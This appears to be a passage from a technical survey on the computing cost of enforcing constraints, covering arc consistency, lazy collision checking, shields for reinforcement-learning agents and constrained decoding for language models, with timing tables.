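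*Arc consistency* also checks the remaining depots against each other. It keeps a value for a variable only if, under each constraint on that variable, the other variable still has a compatible value, called a support. Once A is red, green at C has no support at D, because D has only green left. The program deletes green from C, which leaves C with no values, and rejects red for A before choosing a value for B.

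| Method | Choices tried before finding the solution |
|---|---|
| Backtracking | 17 |
| Forward checking | 9 |
| Arc consistency after each choice | 5 |

If ten depots like B came between A and C, the first two methods would try 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations of channels for those depots before trying blue for A. The program can also avoid this by always moving next to the depot with the fewest channels left. It then goes to C straight after A, and forward checking finds the conflict at once.

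### The time needed for arc consistency

Researchers usually express the running time in terms of e, the number of constraints between pairs of variables, and d, the size of the largest domain. *An Optimal Coarse-Grained Arc Consistency Algorithm* (Bessiere, Régin and colleagues, 2005) compares the standard algorithm, AC-3, with a faster one, AC-2001.

AC-3 examines each of the e constraints in both directions, which gives 2e comparisons. Each comparison takes up to d values of one variable and looks for a support for each among up to d values of the other, so it needs at most d² checks. When a variable loses a value, AC-3 repeats the comparisons that relied on that variable. A variable can lose at most d values, so AC-3 makes each comparison at most about d times. The total is therefore O(ed³).

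AC-2001 stores the last support it found for each value. When it repeats a comparison, it first tests whether that support is still there. If not, it continues from that point in the list instead of starting again. It therefore goes through the list only once for each value, which reduces the total to O(ed²), but it needs memory proportional to ed.

Suppose two variables must be equal and each can take a value from 1 to 11. If one loses the value 11, AC-3 makes 65 checks to remove it from the other. AC-2001 makes none, because the stored support for 11 is gone and no later values remain to check. *On the speed of constraint propagation* (2013) proves that no algorithm that works by deleting unsupported values can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

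Bessiere and colleagues timed both algorithms on a 300 MHz computer:

| Problem | Checks, AC-3 | Checks, AC-2001 | Time, AC-3 | Time, AC-2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 variables, 50 values, nothing to delete | 100,010 | 100,010 | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
| 150 variables, 50 values, many deletions | 2.9 million | 0.7 million | 1.06 s | 0.34 s |
| 300 variables, 300 values, each deletion causes another | 1.4 billion | 41 million | 381 s | 15 s |

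Constraints on more than two variables take much longer to check. If each of e constraints links r variables, and each variable has at most d values, the time bound for the extended version of AC-2001 is O(er²dʳ). With ten values per variable, a constraint on two variables has 100 possible combinations of values, while a constraint on five has 100,000. Solvers therefore use special algorithms for common types of constraint.

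### How much to check at each step

Enforcing arc consistency after each choice takes longer than forward checking, so it saves time overall only if it reduces the search enough. *MAC and Combined Heuristics*, by Bessière and Régin, compares the two on nine classes of random problems. Both programs chose variables with few remaining values first, and the forward-checking program could also jump back to the cause of a failure. The table gives average times for four of the classes.

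| Variables | Values | Constraints | Forward checking | Arc consistency | Ratio of backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | 501 | 6.83 s | 2.66 s | 7 |
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 7.11 s | 1.62 s | 37 |
| 100 | 12 | 120 | 3.79 s | 0.14 s | 870 |
| 350 | 3 | 2,292 | 9.40 s | 4.35 s | 10 |

In the first class, the program with arc consistency took about three times as long per backtrack, but it backtracked only about a seventh as often. Arc consistency was faster in all nine classes. The largest difference was on problems with 350 variables and 524 constraints, where it took 0.07 seconds instead of 31 because it proved without backtracking that they had no solution. Bessière and Régin accept that forward checking is probably enough for very small or easy problems.

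One even stronger check, partition-one arc consistency, tries each value of a variable in turn and enforces arc consistency after each. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Adaptive Constraint Propagation*, Balafrej, Bessiere and Paparrizou compared this check with ordinary arc consistency and a check of intermediate strength on 313 problems, allowing an hour for each. Ordinary arc consistency solved the most problems within five seconds. The intermediate check was ahead between five and about 200 seconds, and after 500 seconds ordinary arc consistency had solved the fewest.

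They also built a program that learns which check to use at each depth of the search tree by comparing how long the subtree below takes to search with each one. The next table shows total times on the problems that every method solved.

| Problems | Arc consistency | Partition-one arc consistency | Learned choice of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing 20 × 20 Latin squares (9 problems) | 10,463 s | 1,888 s | 1,323 s |
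| Assigning radio frequencies (12 problems) | 1.3 s | 9,421 s | 3,192 s |

The learning program solved 309 of the 313 problems, more than any single check. It was slow on the radio problems because it had to keep trying the stronger check to measure how badly that check performed. Choosing one of the three checks at random at each step also worked better overall than using any one of them alone.

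A program can also apply the break-even condition while it searches. In *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, Tolpin and Shimony (2011) applied it to estimates of how many solutions each choice leads to, which the program uses to decide what to try first. Their program calculates an estimate only if the expected saving in search time is greater than the time the calculation takes. On 14 benchmark problems, it calculated about a tenth as many estimates as a program that always calculated them, and its searches took 45% as long on average. The most informative estimates they tested led to the fewest backtracks but the longest searches. These estimates only change the order of the choices, whereas a constraint check removes some of them, so skipping checks could save a different amount of time.

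In *Exploiting the Pruning Power of Strong Local Consistencies Through Parallelization*, Dasygenis and Stergiou (2017) run the stronger checks on separate processors, so that the main search loses little time when a check turns out to be useless. In *A GPU-based Constraint Programming Solver*, Talbot (2026) moves the whole search to a graphics processor (GPU). The solver uses much simpler algorithms than ordinary solvers but is competitive with single-threaded ones on problems from the MiniZinc 2024 challenge, a competition for constraint solvers.

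### Leaving legality checks until later

A program can save time by postponing a test whose result it may never need. In chess, a player can't make a move that leaves their own king under attack. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, many chess programs first generate "pseudo-legal" moves, which follow the rules for each piece, and test the king's safety only when they try a move. Once the program finds a reply that refutes the opponent's last move, it can ignore the other replies. If the first of 35 pseudo-legal replies refutes the move, the program has made one test instead of 35.

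In *Legal or Pseudo-Legal Move generation*, Persson recommends postponing the test of whether a move is legal unless the program needs to know the number of legal moves. Gerd Isenberg replied in the same discussion that testing early lets the program recognise checkmate and stalemate in advance, and that a processor can sometimes run the tests while it waits for data from memory.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root of its search tree, which is the actual position on the board, whereas its predecessor, AlphaZero, removed them everywhere in the tree. For a search that adds 1,600 positions, AlphaZero needs up to 1,600 lists of legal moves and MuZero needs one. MuZero can do this because its neural network quickly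 learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

Some illegal moves still get into the search tree. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game had ended in searches of the board game Gomoku. The share of positions beyond the end of the game rose as the search grew larger and the real game neared its end. These positions can make MuZero's estimates less accurate, but they can't make it play an illegal move, because the root contains only legal ones.

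Checking only the root is enough to enforce a rule about the next move. To keep the drone out of dead ends, a shield or another check that accounts for them would have to supply the list of allowed moves at the root.

### Testing only promising paths for collisions

A robot arm's configuration is the set of its joint angles. A sampling-based motion planner picks configurations at random and connects nearby ones to form a graph, in which each edge is a short motion. To check an edge, the planner calculates where every part of the arm would be at many points along the motion and tests for collisions at each point.

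Lazy planners begin by assuming that every edge is free of collisions. LazySP finds the shortest path to the goal and checks only the edges on that path. If it finds an edge in collision, it deletes that edge and searches again. In *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning*, Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues (2017) analysed how many edges such algorithms check in a probabilistic model, and found that the number is, in the worst case, within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

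The repeated searches also take time, and *Computationally-Efficient Roadmap-based Inspection Planning via Incremental Lazy Search* (2021) notes that they can make planning slower overall. Suppose LazySP needs 20 searches of 5 milliseconds each and checks 300 of a graph's 10,000 edges.

| Method | Each check takes 1 millisecond | Each check takes 1 microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| Check every edge, then search once | 10,005 ms | 15 ms |
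| LazySP | 400 ms | 100 ms |

Faster checks can therefore make it better to check everything first. Planners can also choose something in between. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) describes LWA*, which extends a path by only one step before checking it.

### How much of motion planning is collision checking

*Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) describes collision checking as the dominant computation in sampling-based planning, and *Serialized Red-Green-Gray* (2026) still calls it the bottleneck in many settings. Its share of planning time varies with the planner and the task. On an example problem in *Reducing Collision Checking for Sampling-Based Motion Planning Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the common planners BIT* and RRT* spent a relatively large part of their time on collision checks, whereas LazySP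 spent most of its time searching for paths.

*Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) changed only the order of the collision tests and made RRT-Connect, a widely used planner, about 22% faster. Collision checking must therefore have taken up at least about a fifth of the planner's time.

Collision checking's share of the computation also changes during planning. *Sampling-Based Multi-Modal Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Path Planning* (2025) found that a planner spends more time on collision checks after it finds a first path and starts improving it. But *Collision detection or nearest-neighbor search* (2016) proves that, for several planners, finding each configuration's neighbours eventually takes longer than checking for collisions as the number of samples grows, so collision checking takes up a shrinking share of each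 additional second of planning.

### Checking many positions at once

Thomason and colleagues made collision checks much faster on ordinary processors. Their planner tests eight configurations together using SIMD instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once. It represents the robot as a set of spheres, so each test is a simple distance calculation.

The planner spreads the eight configurations along the motion. For a motion with 80 test points, it first tests points 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70, then points 1, 11, 21 and so on. A motion without collisions takes ten rounds instead of 80 separate tests. A motion that hits something usually fails in an early round, because neighbouring points tend to collide with the same obstacle.

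The table compares the planner with MoveIt, a standard software package, with both running the same planning algorithm. The last column gives results for a small computer that uses up to 7 watts.

| Robot | Joints | MoveIt, median | Vectorised, median | Vectorised, 95% of runs within | Small computer, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 7 | 16.6 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.43 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Fetch | 8 | 243.8 ms | 1.12 ms | 25.2 ms | 5.76 ms |
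| Baxter | 14 | 362.3 ms | 2.32 ms | 23.0 ms | 13.9 ms |

The planner was about 150 to 400 times as fast as MoveIt. Handling eight configurations at once can account for only about a factor of eight. Much of the rest comes from using simpler shapes, generating code for each robot, and stopping as soon as any part collides. The slower runs matter for a robot with a deadline. For the Fetch, one run in 20 took at least 22 times as long as the median, and 0.5% of runs found no path within the limit of a million iterations.

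These checks enforce a hard constraint only if the spheres cover the whole robot and the test points are close enough together. If the points are too far apart, the robot could hit something between two points that both pass the test.

GPUs can test far more positions at once, but sending data to a GPU and back takes tens of microseconds, which could be as long as the entire 40-microsecond planning time for the Panda. For this reason, *VAMP-MR* (2026), which extends the vectorised planner to several robot arms, keeps the checks on the CPU. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) also applies SIMD instructions to planning for several robots.

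Other planners avoid the transfers by running the whole search on the GPU. *CollisionSplatting* (2026) keeps its search tree in GPU memory and extends it with a batch of random samples each round. With 500 samples, 20 test points per motion and eight robot parts, one round tests 80,000 positions. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) also extends its trees in parallel rounds, but it tries a straight line first and starts the tree search only if that isn't enough.

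Avoiding moving obstacles takes more computation because the planner has to check where they will be as well as where they are. *ColNav* (2026) took an average of 22 milliseconds to check 35 candidate paths against five moving objects whose future positions were uncertain. A robot that chose a new path ten times a second would spend 22% of its time on these checks. ColNav's most cautious version had the highest success rate in every test. In a test with manoeuvring objects, the best older method reached the goal in 65% of trials at one level of sensor noise and 30% at another.

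### Tree search with a safety limit

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which can stop whenever the agent has to act. Each simulation follows a path down the tree from the current state, adds a new state, estimates its value and updates the average values along the path. Later simulations concentrate on the branches with the best averages.

To enforce a forbidden-state rule, the search can check each action with one lookup in a precomputed shield and skip the blocked ones. If the shield allows three of the drone's four moves at each step, the number of ten-step plans falls from 1,048,576 to 59,049. To enforce a strict budget, the search tracks how much of the budget each path uses and abandons the path when the total exceeds the limit. Each extra budget requires one more addition and one more comparison per step.

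An agent often searches for a fixed time, so pruning improves the search instead of shortening it. Suppose each simulation takes 1 millisecond and, without checks, a third of them enter forbidden branches. In one second, the agent runs 1,000 simulations, of which 667 are useful. If checking lengthens each simulation to 1.2 milliseconds but keeps them all out of those branches, the agent runs 833 simulations, all useful.

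A limit on expected cost doesn't allow such simple pruning, because a high-cost outcome is acceptable if lower-cost ones balance it. One method, CC-MCP, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as Lagrangian training does. According to *C-MCTS* (2023), CC-MCP adjusts this weight after every simulation, using the average cost recorded at the root. C-MCTS instead trains a network in advance to predict costs and prunes branches whose predicted cost is too high. In the paper's experiments, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP while staying within the cost limit, and it needed fewer planning steps.

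*Threshold UCT* (2024) records a curve at each state that shows the highest expected reward for each level of expected cost. In the earlier example of a slow and a fast route, the curve connects the two routes' results and shows the expected reward from mixing them at any cost limit in between. After each move, the agent updates the limit for the rest of the run. Each simulation combines whole curves instead of updating one average, which takes more time and memory.

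Even a modest search can take too long for a fast-moving robot. The recovery planner by Banerjee and colleagues, which also used tree search, took 0.4 seconds each time it ran.

When the agent can't see its exact state, the search also has to update a belief at every simulated step. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) reduces the number of steps by training a network to estimate a belief's value and the probability of failure from it, so the search doesn't have to follow each path to the end. The network's estimates can be wrong, so the method doesn't prove that the agent stays within its risk limit. If engineers have a shield that provides such a proof, they can apply it only at the root, which takes one lookup per available action regardless of the number of simulations.

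## Whether checking stays cheap as agents act more

A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour and about 315 million in a year, so the best way to enforce a constraint depends partly on how long the agent will operate. If C₀ is the synthesis cost and cₜ is the time spent on constraints at decision t, the total after T decisions is

C(T) = C₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

If every check takes the same time c, the total time for T decisions is C₀ + cT, where C₀ is fixed, so it grows linearly. If each check takes b longer than the one before, as can happen when a check reads the agent's history, this adds about bT²/2, and the total grows quadratically. With b = 1 microsecond, a run of 1,000 decisions takes an extra half second, but a run of a million takes almost six extra days. But the history usually resets with each run, and a million decisions split into 10,000 runs of 100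 take only about 50 extra seconds.

When a language model writes text, each token (a word or part of a word) is a decision, and the vocabulary is the set of actions. In constrained decoding, a program blocks tokens that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. The simplest check reparses the whole file after every token, so its total work grows quadratically with the length of the file. *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models* (2024) describes a checker that processes only the new token, and the time this takes hardly depends on the length of the file. The checker must first parse the surrounding code once, and it takes about 1,000 generated tokens to make up for the time spent on that parse.

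### When synthesis pays for itself

Suppose a shield takes 100 seconds to compute and 10 microseconds to look up, while a run-time check needs no preparation but takes 4 milliseconds. The shield takes less time in total when

100 + 0.00001T < 0.004T

This gives T > 100/0.00399, so the shield has used less total computing time from decision 25,063 onwards. An agent making ten decisions a second reaches that point in about 42 minutes. After a million decisions, the shield has used 110 seconds and the run-time check has used 4,000 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the checks that Scarbro and Mangal timed on a single task covered a similar range, from 9.4 microseconds to 83.1 milliseconds.

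Each change to the model that forces a full rebuild adds another 100 seconds:

| Decisions between rebuilds | Shield's average time per decision | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.01 ms | Run-time check |
| 10,000 | 10.01 ms | Run-time check |
| 100,000 | 1.01 ms | Shield |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 ms | Shield |

Brorholt and colleagues rebuilt shields every 1,000 episodes. If an episode lasts 100 steps, that is 100,000 steps between rebuilds, well past this break-even point. A rebuild also causes a 100-second delay, during which the agent must either stop or rely on a shield that no longer matches its surroundings.

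Constrained decoding involves the same choice between preparing in advance and doing more work during generation. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), earlier methods needed either more than 30 minutes to prepare for a grammar or more than a second per token. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) compares a checker that needs no preparation with DINGO, which processes each grammar in advance. In one test, DINGO needed 13.2 seconds of preparation and then added 0.1 seconds to each text, while the other checker added 0.3 seconds. At those rates, their total times would be equal after 66 texts with the same grammar. But each text in that test had its own grammar, so DINGO had to prepare every time.

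### Updating a shield without rebuilding it

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid rebuilding by proving a whole family of shields safe in advance. Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a point e. The shield lets the train accelerate for one control cycle only if it could still brake in time afterwards:

x + vτ + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/(2B) ≤ e

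Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and τ the length of the cycle. At 20 metres per second, with τ = 1, A = 1 and B = 2, the train needs about 131 metres of clear track. If the shield can count on a braking rate of only 1, the train needs 241 metres. An adaptive shield starts with a cautious figure for the braking rate and improves it as the train takes measurements. The proof covers every valid figure, so the shield only has to update the formula with the new one.

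Measurements are noisy, so each improvement has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the agent a safety budget that limits the total probability of such errors, for example to 0.001 for a whole training run. Once the agent has used up this budget, the shield stops improving but continues to enforce the rule. Synthesis also requires some human work. The four case studies required 32 proofs. Software could complete 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could complete the other five in under an hour.

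| Task | Shield's share of training time | Shield's time per step | Time spent processing measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 14.3% | 2.44 ms | 2.38 ms |
| Train on varied tracks | 2.5% | 0.38 ms | 0.32 ms |
| Robot searching for a bridge | 3.8% | 0.53 ms | 0.48 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 7.2% | 1.02 ms | 0.79 ms |

The shield took less than 15% of training time in every task, and 77–98% of the shield's time went to processing measurements. Processing takes longer when the shield combines more measurements. Searching every combination of past measurements could soon become impractical, so a separate policy, which the agent can learn, chooses which ones to use. Agents with shields never crashed, while those without crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training.

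The percentages would probably be higher after training. The agent no longer updates its neural networks, so each step is shorter and the same 2.44 milliseconds would be a larger share of it.

### Two predictions about larger agents

If an agent takes time p to choose an action without constraints, and checking the constraints adds time c, the relative overhead is c/p. This ratio falls as agents grow if p grows faster than c.

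The best argument that checking will take a falling share of computation is that the safety model can stay small. A drone's shield has to model buildings and wind, whether the drone's moves come from a small table or a huge neural network.

The best argument that checking will take a rising share of computation is that people give more capable agents harder jobs. A faster drone has to look further ahead. One that can also land, recharge and pick up parcels has more actions, reaches more kinds of states and has to follow more rules. Several of these factors multiply each other.

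The table below compares the two predictions using invented numbers. The growing check simulates a backup policy and tests every rule at each simulated step, taking 1 microsecond per test. The pre-shield runs this check on every available action, and the post-shield runs it only on the chosen one.

| | Small agent | Medium agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose an action | 5 ms | 50 ms | 500 ms |
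| Available actions | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Look-ahead, in steps | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Rules | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Share if the check stays at 1 ms | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share with a growing pre-shield | 20% | 200% | 1,000% |
| Share with a growing post-shield | 2% | 4% | 10% |

Whether checking still takes little computation as agents act more depends on how much harder their tasks become and on whether every action must be checked. More states would mainly increase synthesis time and memory use, which the table doesn't include.

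### Larger models under the same constraint

The most direct test is to keep the constraint fixed and enlarge the policy. Researchers have done this with language models, but no comparable study seems to exist for shields or safety filters in reinforcement learning.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* applies one C++ grammar to three sizes of the DeepSeek Coder model. The models filled gaps in programs, and a checker rejected any token that made a valid program impossible. The table gives median results.

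| Model's parameters | Added time per token, two gaps | Overhead share | Added time per token, three gaps | Overhead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5.8 ms | 245% | 11.8 ms | 557% |
| 6.7 billion | 4.6 ms | 90% | 7.7 ms | 153% |
| 33 billion | 4.3 ms | 19% | 6.5 ms | 28% |

With two gaps, the share of time spent on checking was about a thirteenth as large for the largest model as for the smallest, mainly because the largest model takes about ten times as long to produce a token. It also made slightly fewer mistakes, which reduced the checking time. Adding a third gap made the task harder and raised the share for every model, which fits the argument for a rising share.

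Larger models can also reduce the share of time spent enforcing constraints, because they need fewer attempts. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) tests a checker that makes the model try again when its output breaks a rule. On the hardest task, generation with the checker took about 7 times as long for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 3 times as long for an 8-billion one and less than twice as long for a 70-billion one. The checks themselves took little of the extra time, and retries took almost all the rest.

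The share doesn't always fall, though. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforces data-type rules on three sizes of Gemma 2. On one set of problems, the overhead fell from 38% to 29% and then 20% as the models grew. On another, it rose from 35% for the smallest model to 47% for the middle one.

A larger policy isn't necessarily slower either. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On the small computers tested, parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in response time. Response time depended more on how many rounds of calculation a policy used to generate its actions.

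*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter to one such policy. The policy plans eight actions in 243 milliseconds, or about 30 milliseconds per action. The filter has to run before each action and took 49 of the 50 milliseconds available, an overhead share of about 160% (49/30). Solving the quadratic program took only 11 milliseconds, while locating objects in the camera images took 19 and converting them to three-dimensional positions took 9. A small safety model can therefore still need a lot of computation to find out what is around the robot. The filter didn't enforce a hard constraint, because it protected only the robot's hand and 6.5–45.5% of runs, depending on the test, still ended in a collision.

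### More actions and broader rules

A language model chooses among a very large number of tokens, so checking all of them takes far more computation than checking one. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, the checker tests only the token that the model proposes, and the first proposal passes 99.4% of the time. When the checker tested every token instead, all the problems exceeded a five-minute limit.

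Better algorithms can remove this growth. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) notes that earlier methods take time roughly proportional to vocabulary size. The running time of its method doesn't depend on vocabulary size, and it computes masks up to 700 times as fast for programming languages.

Broader rules are harder to speed up. *ChopChop* (2025) checks a program's meaning as well as its grammar, which adds from tens of milliseconds to roughly 200 per token. On the same hardware, a 13-billion-parameter model takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot filter that accepts rules in ordinary language. The filter took more than four times its 50-millisecond limit, partly because it samples many actions to find a safe one close to the robot's choice. Using the filter's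 own safe action instead would be faster, and was about as safe on most tasks.

Some checks can run while the agent is still choosing. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) points out that a program can compute the mask of permitted tokens while the language model computes its scores for the next token. If the mask is ready first, the check adds no delay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models that had to write in JSON, a structured data format. The constraint slowed the models by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, although the researchers had predicted a factor of at least 2. A post-shield can't save time this way because it can't start until the agent has chosen.

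### Switching the shield off where the policy is safe

Most of a shield's work is unnecessary if the agent rarely tries anything unsafe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that enforced 1,000 formulas on trained navigation policies. In the simpler of two tasks, it changed only 5–11% of the actions but made each run 31 to 40 times as long. They reduced this time by finding out in advance where a policy needs the shield:

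1. A program divides the policy's possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the policy never acts unsafely in the regions that look safe. Any region that fails joins the unsafe ones.
3. The program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in the simpler task, into fewer, larger ones that the agent can search quickly.
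4. At run time, the shield switches on only when the agent's input is in one of these regions.

| Task | Time the shield was on | Run length, shield always on | Run length, selective shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 20–71% |

The constraint stays hard if the verifier has proved the policy safe everywhere the shield is off. Corsi and colleagues did this for Particle World in 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy. They skipped it for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the estimates from random samples were the only evidence of safety there.

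Each proof covers one fixed policy, so any further training requires a new proof. The verifier has to analyse the neural network itself, which is an NP-complete problem, whereas an ordinary shield doesn't depend on how the policy works. Corsi and colleagues say it isn't clear how to verify large language models at all. The method may therefore be hardest to use with the largest policies.

### Fewer training steps

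A shield can also save computation by helping the agent learn in fewer steps. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 training steps of 10 milliseconds each, or 1,000 seconds. If a shield lengthens each step to 11 milliseconds but reduces the number of steps to 60,000, training takes 660 seconds. If synthesizing the shield takes another 100 seconds, the total is 760 seconds, which is still 240 seconds less than training without it.

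Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a drone that had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone. Avoiding the second drone was the hardest part to learn, and the shield handled it. The shielded drone learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed, and both eventually earned about the same reward. Pranger and Könighofer likewise found that a shielded agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to escape an opponent.

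Whether learning in fewer steps saves time depends on how long each check takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), all the methods took a similar time to complete 100,000 steps, so learning in even slightly fewer steps would have saved time. Walter and colleagues measured a four- to fivefold slowdown for projection, so an agent using it would have to learn in about a fifth of the steps to take no longer than one without it.

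Shields can slow learning too. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

### Averages and deadlines

Average times determine the total computation, but an agent with a deadline also has to allow for the slowest check. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) compares a fast safety filter with a standard solver in a simulation with two obstacles:

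| | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solver | 0.658 ms | 20.1 ms |
| Fast filter | 0.017 ms | 3.81 ms |
| Speed-up | 38.7 times | 5.3 times |

On a drone that acts 100 times a second, the standard solver's checks would take less than 7% of the available time on average, but the slowest would miss the 10-millisecond deadline. The fast filter would always meet the deadline, though its slowest check takes over 200 times as long as its average one.

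Rare delays matter more the longer an agent operates. If one check in 100,000 is too slow, a drone making 100 decisions a second misses a deadline about every 17 minutes.

Delays also matter more when many copies of a model run together and have to wait for the slowest check. If each check has a 5% chance of being slow, a group of 16 has to wait at 56% of its steps. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), all three models failed to finish one task within 24 hours when run in groups of 16 with a leading grammar checker. With the paper's method, the task took about 1.2 to 2 times as long as without a constraint.

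Engineers can sometimes determine in advance the longest time a decision will take. Wikner, Arnström and Axehill did this in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (2026) for a tiny quadcopter that plans 15 steps ahead within the limits of its motors. It plans 500 times a second, so it has 2 milliseconds for each decision. Its solver tries a sequence of active sets, and a program can divide the possible states into regions where that sequence is always the same. Timing the solver on one state from each region then gives the longest time for any state.

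The analysis covered only states similar to those in a test flight, and Wikner and colleagues relaxed some of the conditions for a formal guarantee. The analysis also required the quadcopter's solver to start from the same active set at every decision, so the solver couldn't reuse the active set from the previous decision. Mestres and colleagues reduced their filter's average time through that kind of reuse.
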